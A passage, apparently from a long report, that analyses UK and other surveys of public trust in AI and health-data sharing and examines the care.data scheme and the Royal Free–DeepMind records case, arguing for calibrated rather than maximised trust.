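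In Germany, too, opinion depends on what the AI is used for. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) cite a national survey about using AI for 71 tasks, in which people rated deciding legal cases as high-risk and of limited benefit to society. They point out that such ratings don't show what people fear, such as wrongful convictions, bias or a lack of empathy. Their own survey therefore asked 488 German adults to describe the risks and benefits of AI that gives legal advice or settles disputes, and to explain how they weighed them.

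### Who benefits

Emily Rempel's 2025 report describes "conversation cafés" in Liverpool, Crewe and Chester, where 32 residents discussed companies' access to health data. Each received £50 for a two-hour session. At each table, residents sorted cards showing examples of companies and types of data. They considered which commercial uses would benefit the public most, which companies should have priority and which non-health data should be linked to health records.

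The organisers asked residents to assume that companies would get access. This produced a more detailed discussion of the terms, but the cafés therefore can't show how many residents would have preferred no commercial access. In a large British exercise that the polling company Ipsos MORI ran in 2016, a quarter of participants preferred research not to happen if it required giving companies access.

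Residents favoured companies they could imagine putting the public good first. They were more open to drug companies and technology providers, whose work they could connect to healthcare, and rejected social media companies and insurers. They wanted companies to pay for access, but did not think payment alone would make it acceptable.

Data into Action's *Public views on organisations accessing health data* (2026) describes a card game played at a family festival in Liverpool in February 2026. Sixteen people each drew random cards that specified an organisation, a type of data, a purpose and a benefit to the community. They rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to approve the request, and how acceptable the project felt "thinking about benefits to the community". Projects that would improve patient care locally received the highest approval scores, while those that offered only payment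 for access scored very low.

The average score was 7 for acceptability but 5.25 for approval. People may have liked what a project offered while doubting whether it should go ahead. Some said they wanted to know more about how the data would be protected and the organisation monitored.

Data into Action's *New report explores what the public wants when organisations access health data* (2026) announced that people care more about why health data is used than about who uses it. The game is very weak evidence for this, because with 16 people and four features varying at random, it cannot reliably separate the effect of the purpose from that of the organisation. In the government's 2024 survey, researchers varied the features of data-sharing proposals systematically and concluded that comfort depended more on who was collecting or using the data than on whether it was anonymous. That conclusion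 does not compare the importance of who uses the data with that of why they use it.

The café discussions suggest that a company's identity and its purpose are hard to separate. Residents judged companies by the purposes they expected them to pursue, and they inferred those purposes from the kind of company it was. If so, an insurer would struggle to gain approval even for a beneficial project, because people would doubt that its stated purpose was the real one.

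NDORMS, a medical research department at the University of Oxford, held eight online focus groups with 41 UK adults to discuss the use of health data for AI research. Participants were more sceptical of companies than of universities and the NHS, but they were less sceptical of companies whose involvement was clearly linked to patient benefit and strictly overseen.

People may also expect something in return for their data besides better care. In *Comfort, trust and benefit*, Plage, Duong and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in Queensland, Australia, where participants rated imaginary cases from 0 to 7 for both trust and benefit. Participants accepted that AI needs data from the community, but they saw sharing it as reciprocal and thought powerful institutions should not expect data unless the community had a say in the rules.

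### What kind of data

People's willingness to share also depends on how personal the data seems. According to Emily Rempel's report, 48% of people in a 2024 Health Foundation survey supported linking NHS records with phone data such as step counts. Sixty-four per cent did not support linking the records with shopping data, and 68% did not support linking them with social media.

The figure for shopping may be less certain than it looks. In a 2023 survey of 1,534 UK residents by Yasemin Hirst and colleagues, which the report also cites, loyalty card records were the most popular kind of commercial data to share for health research. Some people may be willing to share a list of purchases but object to having it linked to their medical history.

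Residents at the cafés asked how intrusive a link would be and how much good it could do. They supported linking health records to data on water quality, for example, but were less keen on camera footage and phone locations. In the exercise described in DARE UK's *NHS England Engagement Series*, participants became more cautious when links involved mental health, substance use or law enforcement. They wanted each project judged on its purpose, data, users and safeguards, rather than a single policy for all.

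Anonymising data does not settle whether people will accept its use. The Oxford participants thought anonymisation essential but not foolproof, particularly for people with rare conditions. In the government survey, anonymity affected people's choices less than the organisation did. People may insist on anonymity in a discussion but still give more weight to other features when they have to choose.

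### Whether a human stays involved

The best evidence about human involvement comes from an experiment within the Health Foundation's survey. All respondents were asked whether they would be happy for the NHS to use AI in six situations. Half were told that staff would check the AI's decisions, and the other half that nobody intended to check them.

With human checking, 50% were happy for AI to choose a medicine or course of treatment for them, and 35% were not. Support was much lower without checking, especially for diagnosis and treatment. Because both groups saw the same six situations, the difference is better evidence of what people care about than asking whether human oversight is important, since almost everyone would say yes.

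Supporting a system on the condition that staff check its output makes sense only if staff don't approve everything automatically. Many people seem to worry that they will. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 64% of respondents worried that doctors would rely too heavily on AI to assess cancer risk.

The Health Foundation also made people choose between pairs of aims for AI in healthcare.

| First aim | Chose it | Second aim | Chose it |
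|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of evidence that tools work | 72% | Tools available quickly | 28% |
| Strict rules and regulations | 71% | Encouraging companies to develop AI in the UK | 29% |
| A human checks the output | 70% | Test results as quickly as possible | 30% |
| Health advice always from a person | 55% | Health advice as quickly as possible | 45% |
| Tools as accurate as possible | 50% | Being able to explain the results | 50% |

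Far more people insisted on a human check than on human contact. The even split between accuracy and explanation is also surprising, because only 8% of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. But the institute asked about automated decisions in general and offered several options, including leaving all decisions to humans. Someone may want a full explanation for a refused loan but care more about accuracy in a cancer diagnosis.

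Most Americans also want humans to stay in control of AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. They may have understood "human control" differently. Some may have been thinking of a doctor checking an AI's diagnosis, and others of preventing AI from escaping human control altogether.

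### What rules apply

When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% in its 2022–23 survey. The institute advises caution about this rise because the two samples differed in composition. Sixty-five per cent chose procedures for appealing against AI decisions, and 61% chose information about how a system had reached a decision about them. In addition, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators, not just companies, to have the power to stop the use of a harmful AI product.

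People could choose as many of these measures as they liked without giving anything up. The Health Foundation's survey made people choose one thing over another, and 71 per cent still preferred strict rules to encouraging British companies. But neither survey measured whether people became more comfortable after a government introduced a rule.

Some of the rules people want concern consent. The Oxford participants suggested cooling-off periods and the ability to withdraw later, and opposed asking patients for consent during stressful moments. Data into Action's *New report highlights public views on health data sharing* (2025) reports that people in earlier workshops in Cheshire and Merseyside supported sharing health data without names for research and planning if there were safeguards, clear communication and a way to opt out.

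The right to appeal or to withdraw records can increase acceptance without increasing trust in the company, much as a bank vault does in Graham and colleagues' comparison.

### Conditional attitudes are not necessarily calibrated

These findings show that most people don't have a single, blanket attitude to AI or data. The same person may welcome AI in cancer diagnosis and reject it in therapy. But a conditional attitude isn't necessarily calibrated, because it can depend on circumstances that have no bearing on how much trust a system deserves.

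Suppose a patient hears about ten data projects, six run by hospitals and four by companies. Four of the hospital projects and two of the company projects deserve her trust, but she accepts every hospital project and rejects every company project.

She has accepted four of the six projects that deserve trust (67%) and two of the four that don't (50%). Going by the type of organisation helps her a little, as the gap of 17 percentage points shows. If hospital and company projects deserved trust equally often, the gap would be zero, though her attitude would be just as conditional.

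The surveys can't fill this gap, because they measure people's opinions of projects, not how well the projects perform or whether they deliver what was promised. But there is indirect evidence on both sides.

Facial recognition provides some of the best evidence that people's attitudes reflect real differences in how well a technology works for them. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 39% of the public were concerned about its use in policing, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. The institute cites research showing that the technology has classified white men's faces more accurately than those of darker-skinned women. A system that makes more mistakes about some people deserves less of their trust, so two people can reasonably disagree about whether to trust it. The research does not show how accurate the British police's current systems are, and people's earlier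 experience of the police may also explain the difference in concern.

The contrast between cancer scans and mental health chatbots is harder to interpret. A scan tool's results are easier to check, so greater confidence in it may be justified. But only 40% of people had heard of AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan, while 86% thought it beneficial, so most of those who approved must have been judging the idea of catching cancer early. They may well be right about the idea, but they would probably have given an inaccurate tool the same rating.

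In the Health Foundation's survey, 32% agreed that AI is safe to use for patient care and 23% disagreed. The remaining 45% either neither agreed nor disagreed or did not know, which may be the best-calibrated answer for people who have no particular tool in mind.

### How much people know

Most people know little about what happens to their data. Understanding Patient Data (2026) reviewed more than 100 UK sources. In a 2023 survey it cites, 61% of 7,100 people said they knew very little or nothing about how the NHS uses data. In another, 61% assumed that a single NHS patient record already existed, although the government was still planning one in 2026.

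People also know little about AI. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) reports a survey of 3,727 UK adults by the Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos in May and June 2025. Thirty-four per cent said they knew at least a fair amount about AI, 54% a little and 11% nothing. The uses that affect people most may be the least familiar. Only 18% of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, but 59% were concerned about it once the institute described it.

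Many people also don't know what they have agreed to. In England, patients can opt out of having their confidential records used for research and planning, and 5.6% had done so by the end of May 2026. In that month's poll, 27% thought they had opted out, and a further 36% did not know they could. The 27% is far higher than the 5.6%, though the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the poll covered the whole UK and there are other ways to opt out.

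Understanding Patient Data suggests that opting out often reflects informed caution, since people who say they have done so use the NHS's app more than average and have more confidence in its data security. The poll's own figures suggest confusion as well. Among people who were comfortable with the use of their data, 41% said they had opted out. If "comfortable" means the 40% who gave that answer without conditions, only about 18% of everyone else had opted out. (It can't include those who said it depended, because 41% of that larger group would exceed the total.)

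The people most comfortable with data use were more than twice as likely to say they had opted out of it. Some may support data use in general but want control over their own records. Others may have ticked a box and misremembered what it was for. Women were also less likely than men to tell the pollster they had opted out, but in the official records they are more likely to have done so.

More knowledge may not change opinions much. The share of the public who said they knew at least something about how the NHS uses health data rose from 34% to 39% between 2023 and 2025, while the Health Foundation found that preferences about particular uses stayed stable. The Foundation suggests that preferences rest on values, which change slowly, but a rise of five percentage points is too small to test this. Even if all the newly informed people had changed their minds, the averages would have moved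 by at most five points if nobody else had.

### What people go by instead

The surveys on who holds data suggest that people who know little about a system can judge it by its owner. This works when the owner's reputation comes from handling data well, rather than from something unrelated, such as the kindness of a hospital's nurses.

Experience of healthcare is another common cue. Understanding Patient Data's review found that people with good experiences were generally more willing to share data, and that views varied more with experience than with demographic characteristics. Some experiences are directly relevant. A patient who has struggled to correct mistakes in her records has learned something about how the hospital manages data and is right to take it into account.

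News stories reach many people who have no such experience, but they are an unreliable guide. Understanding Patient Data says that stories about the risks of health data reach audiences 110 times larger than stories about its benefits do. It compared the monthly visitors of the outlets that publish each kind, about 474 million against 4.3 million. The first total is nearly seven times the UK's population, so it must count many people repeatedly or include readers abroad, and most visitors to a newspaper's website won't have read its stories about health data. The imbalance is probably real, but the ratio doesn't measure how many people saw each kind of story.

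In spring 2026 the press reported that someone had offered data from UK Biobank, a large collection of volunteers' health information, for sale in China. In the May poll, 43% of those who remembered stories about UK Biobank said the stories had made them more supportive of using patient data, and 24% said they had not. This would be the opposite of calibrated trust if people were reacting to the attempted sale, but the pollster did not show anyone the stories, so some may have been thinking of medical discoveries. Others may have used the question to express general support for research.

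Coverage of Palantir, an American company that supplies an NHS data platform, had a different effect. About as many people said it had made them more supportive (35%) as said it had not (33%), but 41% said it had made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, against 29% who said it had not. People can evidently separate their view of data use from their view of a supplier. The poll could not show whether they judged the supplier correctly.

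Using AI seems to affect attitudes too. Gilbert and Zandermann report that 26% of weekly users see AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of people who don't use it. They think trust and use reinforce each other. Users may have learned that many fears are exaggerated, but someone who finds a chatbot helpful with emails has learned almost nothing about AI in policing or welfare. Kieslich and colleagues also cite research in which people who knew more about AI tended to underestimate its risks.

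"Knowing more" can mean several things, which may explain why surveys disagree about its effects. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's analysis, people who had heard of a use of AI were more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns, except for facial recognition and general-purpose chatbots. People with degrees were less likely to think so for most uses. Hearing of a technology may make it seem normal, and education may make people more critical, but neither means that people know the technology's error rate.

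NHS staff should be better informed about AI than the public, and they are more positive about it. The Health Foundation surveyed 2,027 of them, and 80% supported using AI for patient care, compared with 54% of the public. Half agreed that AI is more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness, compared with 24% of the public. Staff see more of the technology, but they also stand to gain if it reduces their workload, and the sample included clerks as well as doctors. The statement about diagnosis didn't name a tool or an illness, so neither agreeing nor disagreeing with it can be right in every case.

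### What surveys cannot show

A small change in the answers a survey offers can create or remove a majority. NHS England's 2024 survey found that 83% of people trusted the NHS to keep patient data secure. In the May 2026 poll, only 52% were confident that it had strong protections. Confidence may have fallen, as it did within that poll, from 58% in July 2025. But the 2024 survey made people agree or disagree, while the poll also let them say they were unsure, which 27% did. About a fifth gave a negative answer in each, so many of the 83% may have had no real view.

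People's answers about imaginary situations also differ from their behaviour in real ones. Goodman and colleagues added up people's trust in family, the NHS and technology companies, and found that those with higher totals were less likely to have used a device to track their health. Yet people who trusted the NHS or technology companies more were more willing to use such a device in future. Goodman and colleagues suggest that people who track their own health may do so because they distrust institutions, while those who trust the health system see less need to. Cost and a lack of interest may also matter.

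One person can even give two answers, depending on the role they have in mind, and a survey would record only one of them. A member of the Oxford focus groups said that with her "person-hat" on she had many reservations about sharing her data, especially with companies, but with her "patient-hat" on she would share it with almost anyone if that sped up treatment for her long-term condition.

Detailed scenarios make hypothetical choices more realistic, but they can make it harder to tell what people are reacting to. In one of the Queensland scenarios, a diabetes patient learns that her hospital is training an AI system on patients' records with the names removed. A year later, she discovers that a helpful app she uses runs on the same system and also draws on her diet, family history and social background. The scenario is good for starting a discussion, but because the benefit to her, the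 type of data and the form of consent have all changed, a change in someone's rating could be due to any of them.

National averages can hide disagreement between groups. AP-NORC's poll found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too quickly, but the figure was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. In a Health Foundation survey in Britain, 38% of the public expected AI to improve the quality of care and 19% expected it to make care worse. Among people in the lowest of six social grades, which includes casual workers and those who depend on state benefits, 22% expected better care and 28% expected worse. A health service that relied on the average might introduce AI first in the places where people least want it.

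Opinion polls also miss people who use a system they disapprove of. Seven per cent of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents had used a mental health chatbot, which the survey described as a tool that private companies usually develop for the purpose. King's Health Partners (2026), a London health research partnership, found that 10% of the public had used AI for therapy or wellbeing support instead of a trained professional. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* gives a much higher figure.

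The differences may depend partly on what people count as a mental health chatbot. Among those in the charity's poll who had used chatbots for mental health support, 66% had used general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT and 29% specialised ones. Someone who tells a pollster that mental health chatbots are a bad idea may still talk to ChatGPT about her depression when no therapist is available. Among the same users, 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis, and 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide.

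## Why have data projects lost public support, and should more trust be the aim?

Surveys mostly ask people about hypothetical data projects. In England, two real projects involving millions of medical records ran into trouble in the 2010s. NHS England, which oversees the health service there, sent every household a leaflet about a scheme called care.data, but never carried it out because of strong opposition. The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave its patients' records to DeepMind, Google's AI company, without telling them first.

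### The plan for care.data

The NHS already had a central database of hospital treatment. Under the care.data scheme, it would also extract data every month from the records of general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors most patients see first, and link it to the hospital data. A 2012 law had given a new public body, the Health and Social Care Information Centre, the power to collect identifiable records from GPs without patients' consent. The scheme's six aims ranged from giving patients more choice to boosting the economy by attracting medical research to England.

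The scheme would include patients unless they opted out. The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped but your health data could still be shared* describes two kinds of objection that the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, promised in April 2013. A "type 1" objection would keep a patient's GP records from going to the information centre, and a "type 2" objection would stop the centre from passing on any data it held about the patient.

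In January 2014 NHS England began sending leaflets to 26.5 million households, as it announced in *Better Information Means Better Care* (2014). The leaflets were part of a £2 million publicity campaign. According to Digital Health's *Care.data campaign leaflet slammed*, NHS England and the information centre had to send them because GPs had raised concerns about consent and confidentiality.

The leaflet did little to answer those concerns. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) lists its faults. It covered the benefits of sharing data but not the risks, although the information centre had acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with rare diseases. It did not explain clearly who would get the data, for what purposes or on what terms. It had no opt-out form, and it named care.data only when directing readers to a website. Because it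 was addressed to the household, many people may have taken it for junk mail.

The government halted the care.data scheme on 18 February 2014, days before it was due to start, Pulse Today reports. Critics included the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners. NHS England then planned a trial in four regions, and this time intended to post patients an opt-out form. In *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015), it said that it had still collected no data from GPs and that the care.data opt-out was not yet in operation. It closed the programme on 6 July 2016, the day Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of health records, published a review of data security and consent.

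More than a million people, about 2% of England's population, had opted out of care.data, according to ITPro's *NHS axes care.data scheme*. The rest had not necessarily agreed to take part. Some presumably supported the scheme, and others never saw the leaflet.

### Social licence

Carter and colleagues use the idea of a social licence to explain why the scheme failed even though it was legal. A social licence is public consent beyond what the law requires, and people can withdraw it. The idea comes partly from writing about the mining industry, where a company may have every permit it needs and still face protests and costly delays if local people think it behaves badly.

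Carter and colleagues argue that care.data lacked a social licence for three reasons. First, it gave people few signs that anyone was looking after their interests. People who join a medical study don't usually master the details of the consent form, but being asked properly by someone they have reason to trust reassures them. The leaflet that care.data sent to people's homes did not have this effect. Second, the scheme changed what patients could expect of their GPs, who had always kept their records confidential and now had to hand them over every month. Third, people could not be sure that the scheme served the public, because one of its aims was economic growth and it wasn't clear what companies would be allowed to do with data from private consultations.

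They conclude that such a scheme needs at least protection from exploitation, a clear public benefit, and reciprocity, which begins with two-way communication. It doesn't need everyone's agreement, but people who disagree with a decision should still be able to see it as defensible. The University of Edinburgh (2021) adds that an organisation must keep earning its social licence and can lose it at any point in a project.

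The explanation isn't circular, because protests aren't the only evidence that the licence was missing. NHS England could have checked before January 2014 whether the leaflet mentioned risks or whether the rules on companies were clear. But Carter and colleagues did not interview objectors, so they can't say which of the three failings mattered most. Perhaps many people would have accepted the same scheme if the leaflet had included a form.

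### Did people trust care.data too little?

SC Magazine's *NHS England single patient database scrapped* reports that Caldicott's review concluded "the public does trust the NHS with confidential data". If that is right, a general lack of trust in the NHS can't have caused care.data to fail. A patient could trust the NHS to keep her records for her treatment and still refuse to let it share them with organisations it had not named.

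Some objectors probably overestimated the danger. Tjeerd-Pieter van Staa and colleagues, writing about the closure in 2016, note that large-scale use of health data could improve care and research, and that people worry about privacy even when the risk of disclosure is extremely small. But *Care.data and access to UK health records*, a 2015 study, judged that the scheme protected anonymity poorly, had an unsuitable opt-out and lacked clear criteria for access. The government also accepted that there was room for improvement. Its *Review of health and care data security and consent* noted that Caldicott's proposed opt-out went further than the one planned for care.data, and supported stronger criminal penalties for identifying people from anonymised data.

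Patients had to decide about care.data on the evidence available in early 2014, and they couldn't match their trust to safeguards that nobody had described to them. Refusing was therefore reasonable, even if the safeguards would have proved adequate, which nobody will ever know. But concluding from the leaflet that no researcher should ever see medical records went well beyond the evidence.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

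In 2015 the Royal Free asked DeepMind to build an app that would warn doctors when a patient might have acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function. The app, later named Streams, applied a standard NHS rule to blood test results and sent alerts to doctors' phones, without using any AI.

The High Court's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), a lawsuit over the project, describes how the records were shared. Google and the Royal Free signed an agreement on 29 September 2015. The next month, the Royal Free sent DeepMind up to four years of past records and redirected a continuous feed of new ones to it. The records could include a patient's name, address, date of birth and ethnic origin, along with admissions, test results and sometimes a doctor's notes. Both sides accepted that nobody had told the patients, asked for their consent or given them a chance to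 opt out.

DeepMind announced the project in February 2016 without mentioning how much data it held. The magazine *New Scientist* revealed the amount two months later. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, also point out that the agreement covered much more than kidneys, allowing DeepMind to build tools for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems". DeepMind maintains that it used the records only for Streams.

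The Royal Free's legal basis was "implied consent for direct care". Doctors rely on this every day. A GP who refers a patient to a specialist, for example, can assume that the patient is happy for the specialist to see her notes. In *Communication, expectations, innovation*, the National Data Guardian explained that the Royal Free could not use this basis because developing or testing a technology is not direct care, even if doctors will later use it to treat people.

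The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, agreed. On 3 July 2017 it ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. In its statement on the ruling, *Royal Free* (2017), the ICO added that patients were not adequately informed and would not reasonably have expected this use of their records. The ICO did not fine the Royal Free, but had it commit to establishing a proper legal basis, assessing the risks to privacy and commissioning an independent audit. According to the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, the Royal Free had carried out a privacy assessment, but only after DeepMind had received the data.

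The ICO was also not persuaded that testing the app required 1.6 million records. The companies replied in court that all the records were in the system during the tests with real patients, but that those tests used the data of only about 200 to 300 people. The judge did not settle the point. If the companies are right, far fewer patients had their records looked at than the ICO's ruling suggests. But that would also mean the tests used the records of fewer than one in 5,000 of the patients whose data DeepMind held, which would make it harder to explain why DeepMind needed the rest 16 months before doctors began using the app.

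Patients had never heard of the project before the press reported on it, so they could neither trust nor distrust it. But they were already depending on several parties.

| Patients depended on | For what | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Royal Free | Sharing identifiable records only on a proper legal basis | It broke data protection law, then made the changes the ICO required |
| DeepMind | Using the records only for Streams | DeepMind says it did, but its contract allowed more |
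| Streams | Warning doctors about kidney injury | It sent an estimated 52,000 alerts, but it is unclear how many were right or changed a patient's treatment |
| The ICO | Finding and correcting misuse | It ruled 21 months after the transfer |

A patient who trusted the Royal Free to keep her records from outside companies trusted it too much. Once she knew the facts, she had good reason to trust it less with records, but not to doubt its surgeons. Distrust of DeepMind was also partly justified. The company promised never to link the records to Google accounts, but Powles and Hodson found that its agreements gave this promise little or no legal force. However, someone who was certain that Google was already using the records for advertising had no evidence.

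### Whose expectations count?

The dispute over the Royal Free continued long after the ruling. The law firm Linklaters, which carried out the audit, concluded in 2018 that the Royal Free had not breached its duty of confidence to patients. One of its main arguments was that a breach depends on the conscience of the clinician who shares the information. Caldicott, in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use* (2019), said that a breach depends on what patients could reasonably expect. Her standard was that data use should bring them "no surprises".

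Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of all 1.6 million people. This kind of group claim can succeed only if every member has a case, so the court had to consider the member with the weakest case, whose record might contain nothing sensitive. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal in December 2024, as Claims Journal (2024) reports. The courts did not decide whether patients with more sensitive records were wronged, so the rulings don't vindicate the project.

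In *Private by default*, Mourby (2025) argues that English courts have too much freedom to decide what privacy patients can reasonably expect. One of her main examples is a 2015 case about the NHS giving information on certain overseas patients to the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration. The disclosure could affect the patients' right to stay in Britain and see their families. The Court of Appeal ruled that the patients had no reasonable expectation of privacy towards the Home Office because they could have anticipated the disclosure.

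This case shows a weakness in "no surprises". Expecting something can mean predicting it or believing one is owed it. A migrant who reads on a hospital poster that the hospital will report her to the Home Office won't be surprised when it does, but she may still believe it should keep her treatment confidential. If only predictions count, an institution can reduce its patients' rights by announcing that it will ignore them.

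Mourby proposes that courts should presume that patients have a right to privacy whenever anyone uses their identifiable records for something other than their care. Whoever used the records could still present evidence that no privacy was at stake, or show that the use was necessary and proportionate. An organisation planning a project like Streams would then no longer be tempted to hope that patients' privacy rights don't apply.

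### From a lack of knowledge to a lack of trust

The care.data leaflet is a good example of the deficit model, the belief that information will win people over. Emily Rempel and colleagues quote critics' summary of the model as "to know science is to love it". When the leaflets went out, NHS England's chief data officer, Geraint Lewis, wrote *Better information means better care* to explain why patients could be confident about sharing their records. He suggested that newspapers had given people the wrong idea of the scheme.

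He may well have been right about some of the newspapers, and officials should correct false stories. But the deficit model also implies that the best-informed people will object least. Two of the leading critics of care.data were organisations of doctors, who knew more about medical records than almost anyone the leaflet was meant to reassure.

Care.data arguably never tested the model, because its leaflet was so uninformative. A better leaflet might have won over people who feared things the scheme would never have done, but not a patient who fully understood the scheme and did not want companies to profit from what she had told her doctor. More information would not change her mind, because she disagrees with the scheme's aims.

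In Britain, the shift from supplying information to building trust followed the 1990s arguments over genetically modified crops and BSE, or "mad cow disease". In 2000, a House of Lords committee declared a crisis of trust in science, and by the mid-2000s organisers were holding public events about nanotechnology to build trust.

DeepMind gave a good explanation of what went wrong at the Royal Free in a statement made after the ICO's ruling and quoted by the High Court. It admitted that it had wrongly thought of its work as technology for clinicians and had failed to see that it should answer to patients and the public. A lack of knowledge or trust among patients does not explain the failure. They lacked information only because nobody had given them any, and they had not lost trust in the hospital when it sent off their records.

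### Why more trust is a poor aim

Rempel and colleagues, drawing on Jack Stilgoe and others, warn that an effort to manufacture trust can look untrustworthy. This is an argument and not an experimental result, but it makes sense. A reassuring campaign is weak evidence that an organisation can be trusted, because any organisation can pay for one, and those with something to hide have more reason to.

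Suppose a patient thinks there is an 80% chance that a company is honest. She believes that 30% of honest companies would advertise how much they care about her privacy, but 60% of dishonest ones would. When she sees such an advertisement, the odds that the company is honest fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so she is right to trust it less and lower her estimate to 67%.

A general campaign for trust in data sharing could do more harm if it succeeded than if it failed, because it would make people more willing to accept every project. Like a general warning about a cancer tool, it would not help anyone tell good from bad.

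The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the best-known case against seeking more trust in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and a 2013 talk. She thinks the aim should be well-placed trust, trusting people who are trustworthy and refusing to trust people who aren't. The victims of Bernard Madoff, who ran one of the largest frauds in history, would have been better off trusting him less. To place trust well, people must judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

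On this view, organisations can't build or rebuild trust, because it is for other people to give. But they can behave in a trustworthy way and provide evidence of it that people can use. O'Neill doubts that openness is enough, since most people can't judge an organisation by reading piles of its documents. She suggests that organisations instead make themselves vulnerable to the people whose trust they want, as a shop does when it promises to take back anything a customer doesn't like.

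For a data scheme, the equivalent is an opt-out that is easy to use at any time. Patients can use it to punish bad behaviour, so an honest scheme risks less by offering it than a dishonest one does. Care.data's organisers did nearly the opposite by sending out leaflets without an opt-out form.

A difficulty for O'Neill is that few patients have the time or knowledge to judge a national database, even with good evidence. Most have to rely on someone else's judgement, though their trust can still be well calibrated. A patient who opposed care.data because the doctors' organisations did was relying on people who understood the records and had a duty to their patients. But those organisations also had their own interests, including control over the records, so she would have been unwise to treat their view as final.

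### When distrust has a history

Some groups also trust less than others, and some of those who trust least have the best reasons. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated so that they could observe the disease. In Britain, the NHS passed patients' details to the Home Office, and those patients learned that going to hospital could affect their right to stay in the country. A campaign that raised these groups' trust to the national average would remove a difference that may be justified.

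The argument depends on present risks as well as the past. People with less power often have more to lose if a project goes wrong, and less chance of putting it right. Suppose two women each think there is a 95% chance that a hospital will keep their records to itself. If it does, each would gain 1 unit of benefit from sharing her records. If it doesn't, one woman, a citizen with a secure job, would lose 5 units, while the other, a migrant whom the Home Office might deport, would lose 50.

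A person should share her records if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss. If p is the chance that the hospital keeps them to itself, B the benefit and H the harm, this means

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (B + H)

To share her records, the citizen needs at least a 5/6 (83%) chance that the hospital is trustworthy, and the migrant needs at least 50/51 (98%). If both put the chance at 95%, the citizen should share her records and the migrant should refuse. Both may be perfectly calibrated, so telling the migrant to be more trusting would be bad advice.

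People can still draw the wrong lesson from history. Someone who refuses every medical project because of the Tuskegee study is judging today's hospitals by what other researchers did, and she will miss some projects that would help her. Refusal can also harm the whole group. If few migrants share their records, researchers will know less about their illnesses and may build tools that work less well for them, which would give migrants another reason for distrust. The better solution is to make sharing records less harmful. A law that stopped hospitals from giving records to the Home Office would bring migrants' risk closer to that of citizens, without requiring migrants to believe anything new.

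### What too little trust costs

Refusing a data project can also do harm, though critics of trust-building can make it sound as if refusing were always safe. In its application for ethical approval, DeepMind wrote that acute kidney injury is associated with up to 100,000 deaths a year in British hospitals, and that the right care could prevent up to 30% of them. An alert can prevent only some of those deaths, since a doctor must also act in time. But if patients' distrust kept a good alert system out of hospitals, some patients would die as a result.

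Researchers had complained about excessive caution long before care.data. Carter and colleagues describe a 2006 report by the Academy of Medical Sciences, which argued that NHS organisations would rarely release records unless patients had consented or the records were anonymous, even where the law allowed them to. The academy believed the public would support a bolder approach. Care.data suggests this was too optimistic, but the comparison is imperfect because someone who would gladly help medical researchers might still object to a scheme that also aimed at economic growth and did not make clear which companies would get the data.

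Governments also need a form of consent that works in practice. Asking millions of patients about every study would be expensive, and many would never answer. Those who did might differ from the rest in age, health or education, so the results might not apply to everyone else. An opt-out scheme avoids most of these problems by including people who do nothing, but it depends on most of them being content to stay in, so a government that runs one has to care whether people trust it.

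These are good reasons to correct undertrust, but they apply only where a project deserves more trust than it gets. A government therefore has to find out whether a project deserves more trust before trying to persuade anyone.

Close monitoring of data users can make trust less necessary. Graham and colleagues compare it to a parent watching a babysitter through hidden cameras while out for the evening. The parent may be sure that the child is safe, but doesn't trust the babysitter. Graham and colleagues think it is reasonable to want such assurance about health records, and suggest that people who run data schemes may need to stop talking about building public trust. Their argument is persuasive for trust in the researchers who use the data, but patients never see the results of the monitoring, so they still have to trust whoever does it.

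### When calibrated trust ends in refusal

Better-calibrated trust would raise support for a good project that people had been too suspicious of, and lower it for a bad one that they had trusted too much. The share of patients who opt out is therefore a poor measure of whether their trust is calibrated. A better test would be whether people refuse badly run projects more often than well-run ones.

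Trust is also only part of the decision. A patient may be certain that researchers will keep every promise and still refuse because she has a religious objection to the study, so her refusal doesn't mean she has misjudged how much trust they deserve.

People who consent to share their data may later have good reason to reconsider. A volunteer who joined UK Biobank because she thought the data would be secure may have been right to, given the evidence she had. After the reported attempt to sell Biobank data in China, she could reasonably ask how the data got out, and leave if the answer did not satisfy her.

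## Can published principles of good practice earn trust?

Many organisations publish principles of good practice, which state how they will handle data or AI, to show that they deserve trust. Principles alone are weak evidence of this. They become better evidence when people can check whether the organisation follows them.

### From a promise to a reason for trust

Suppose the company that built the cancer tool promises to use patients' records only for that tool. Checking whether it keeps the promise requires a record of what the company does with the data and an independent person to compare that record with the promise. The company also has to face consequences if it breaks the promise. If any of these is missing, patients' trust can easily end up too high or too low.

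| What is needed | In the cancer tool project | What can happen without it |
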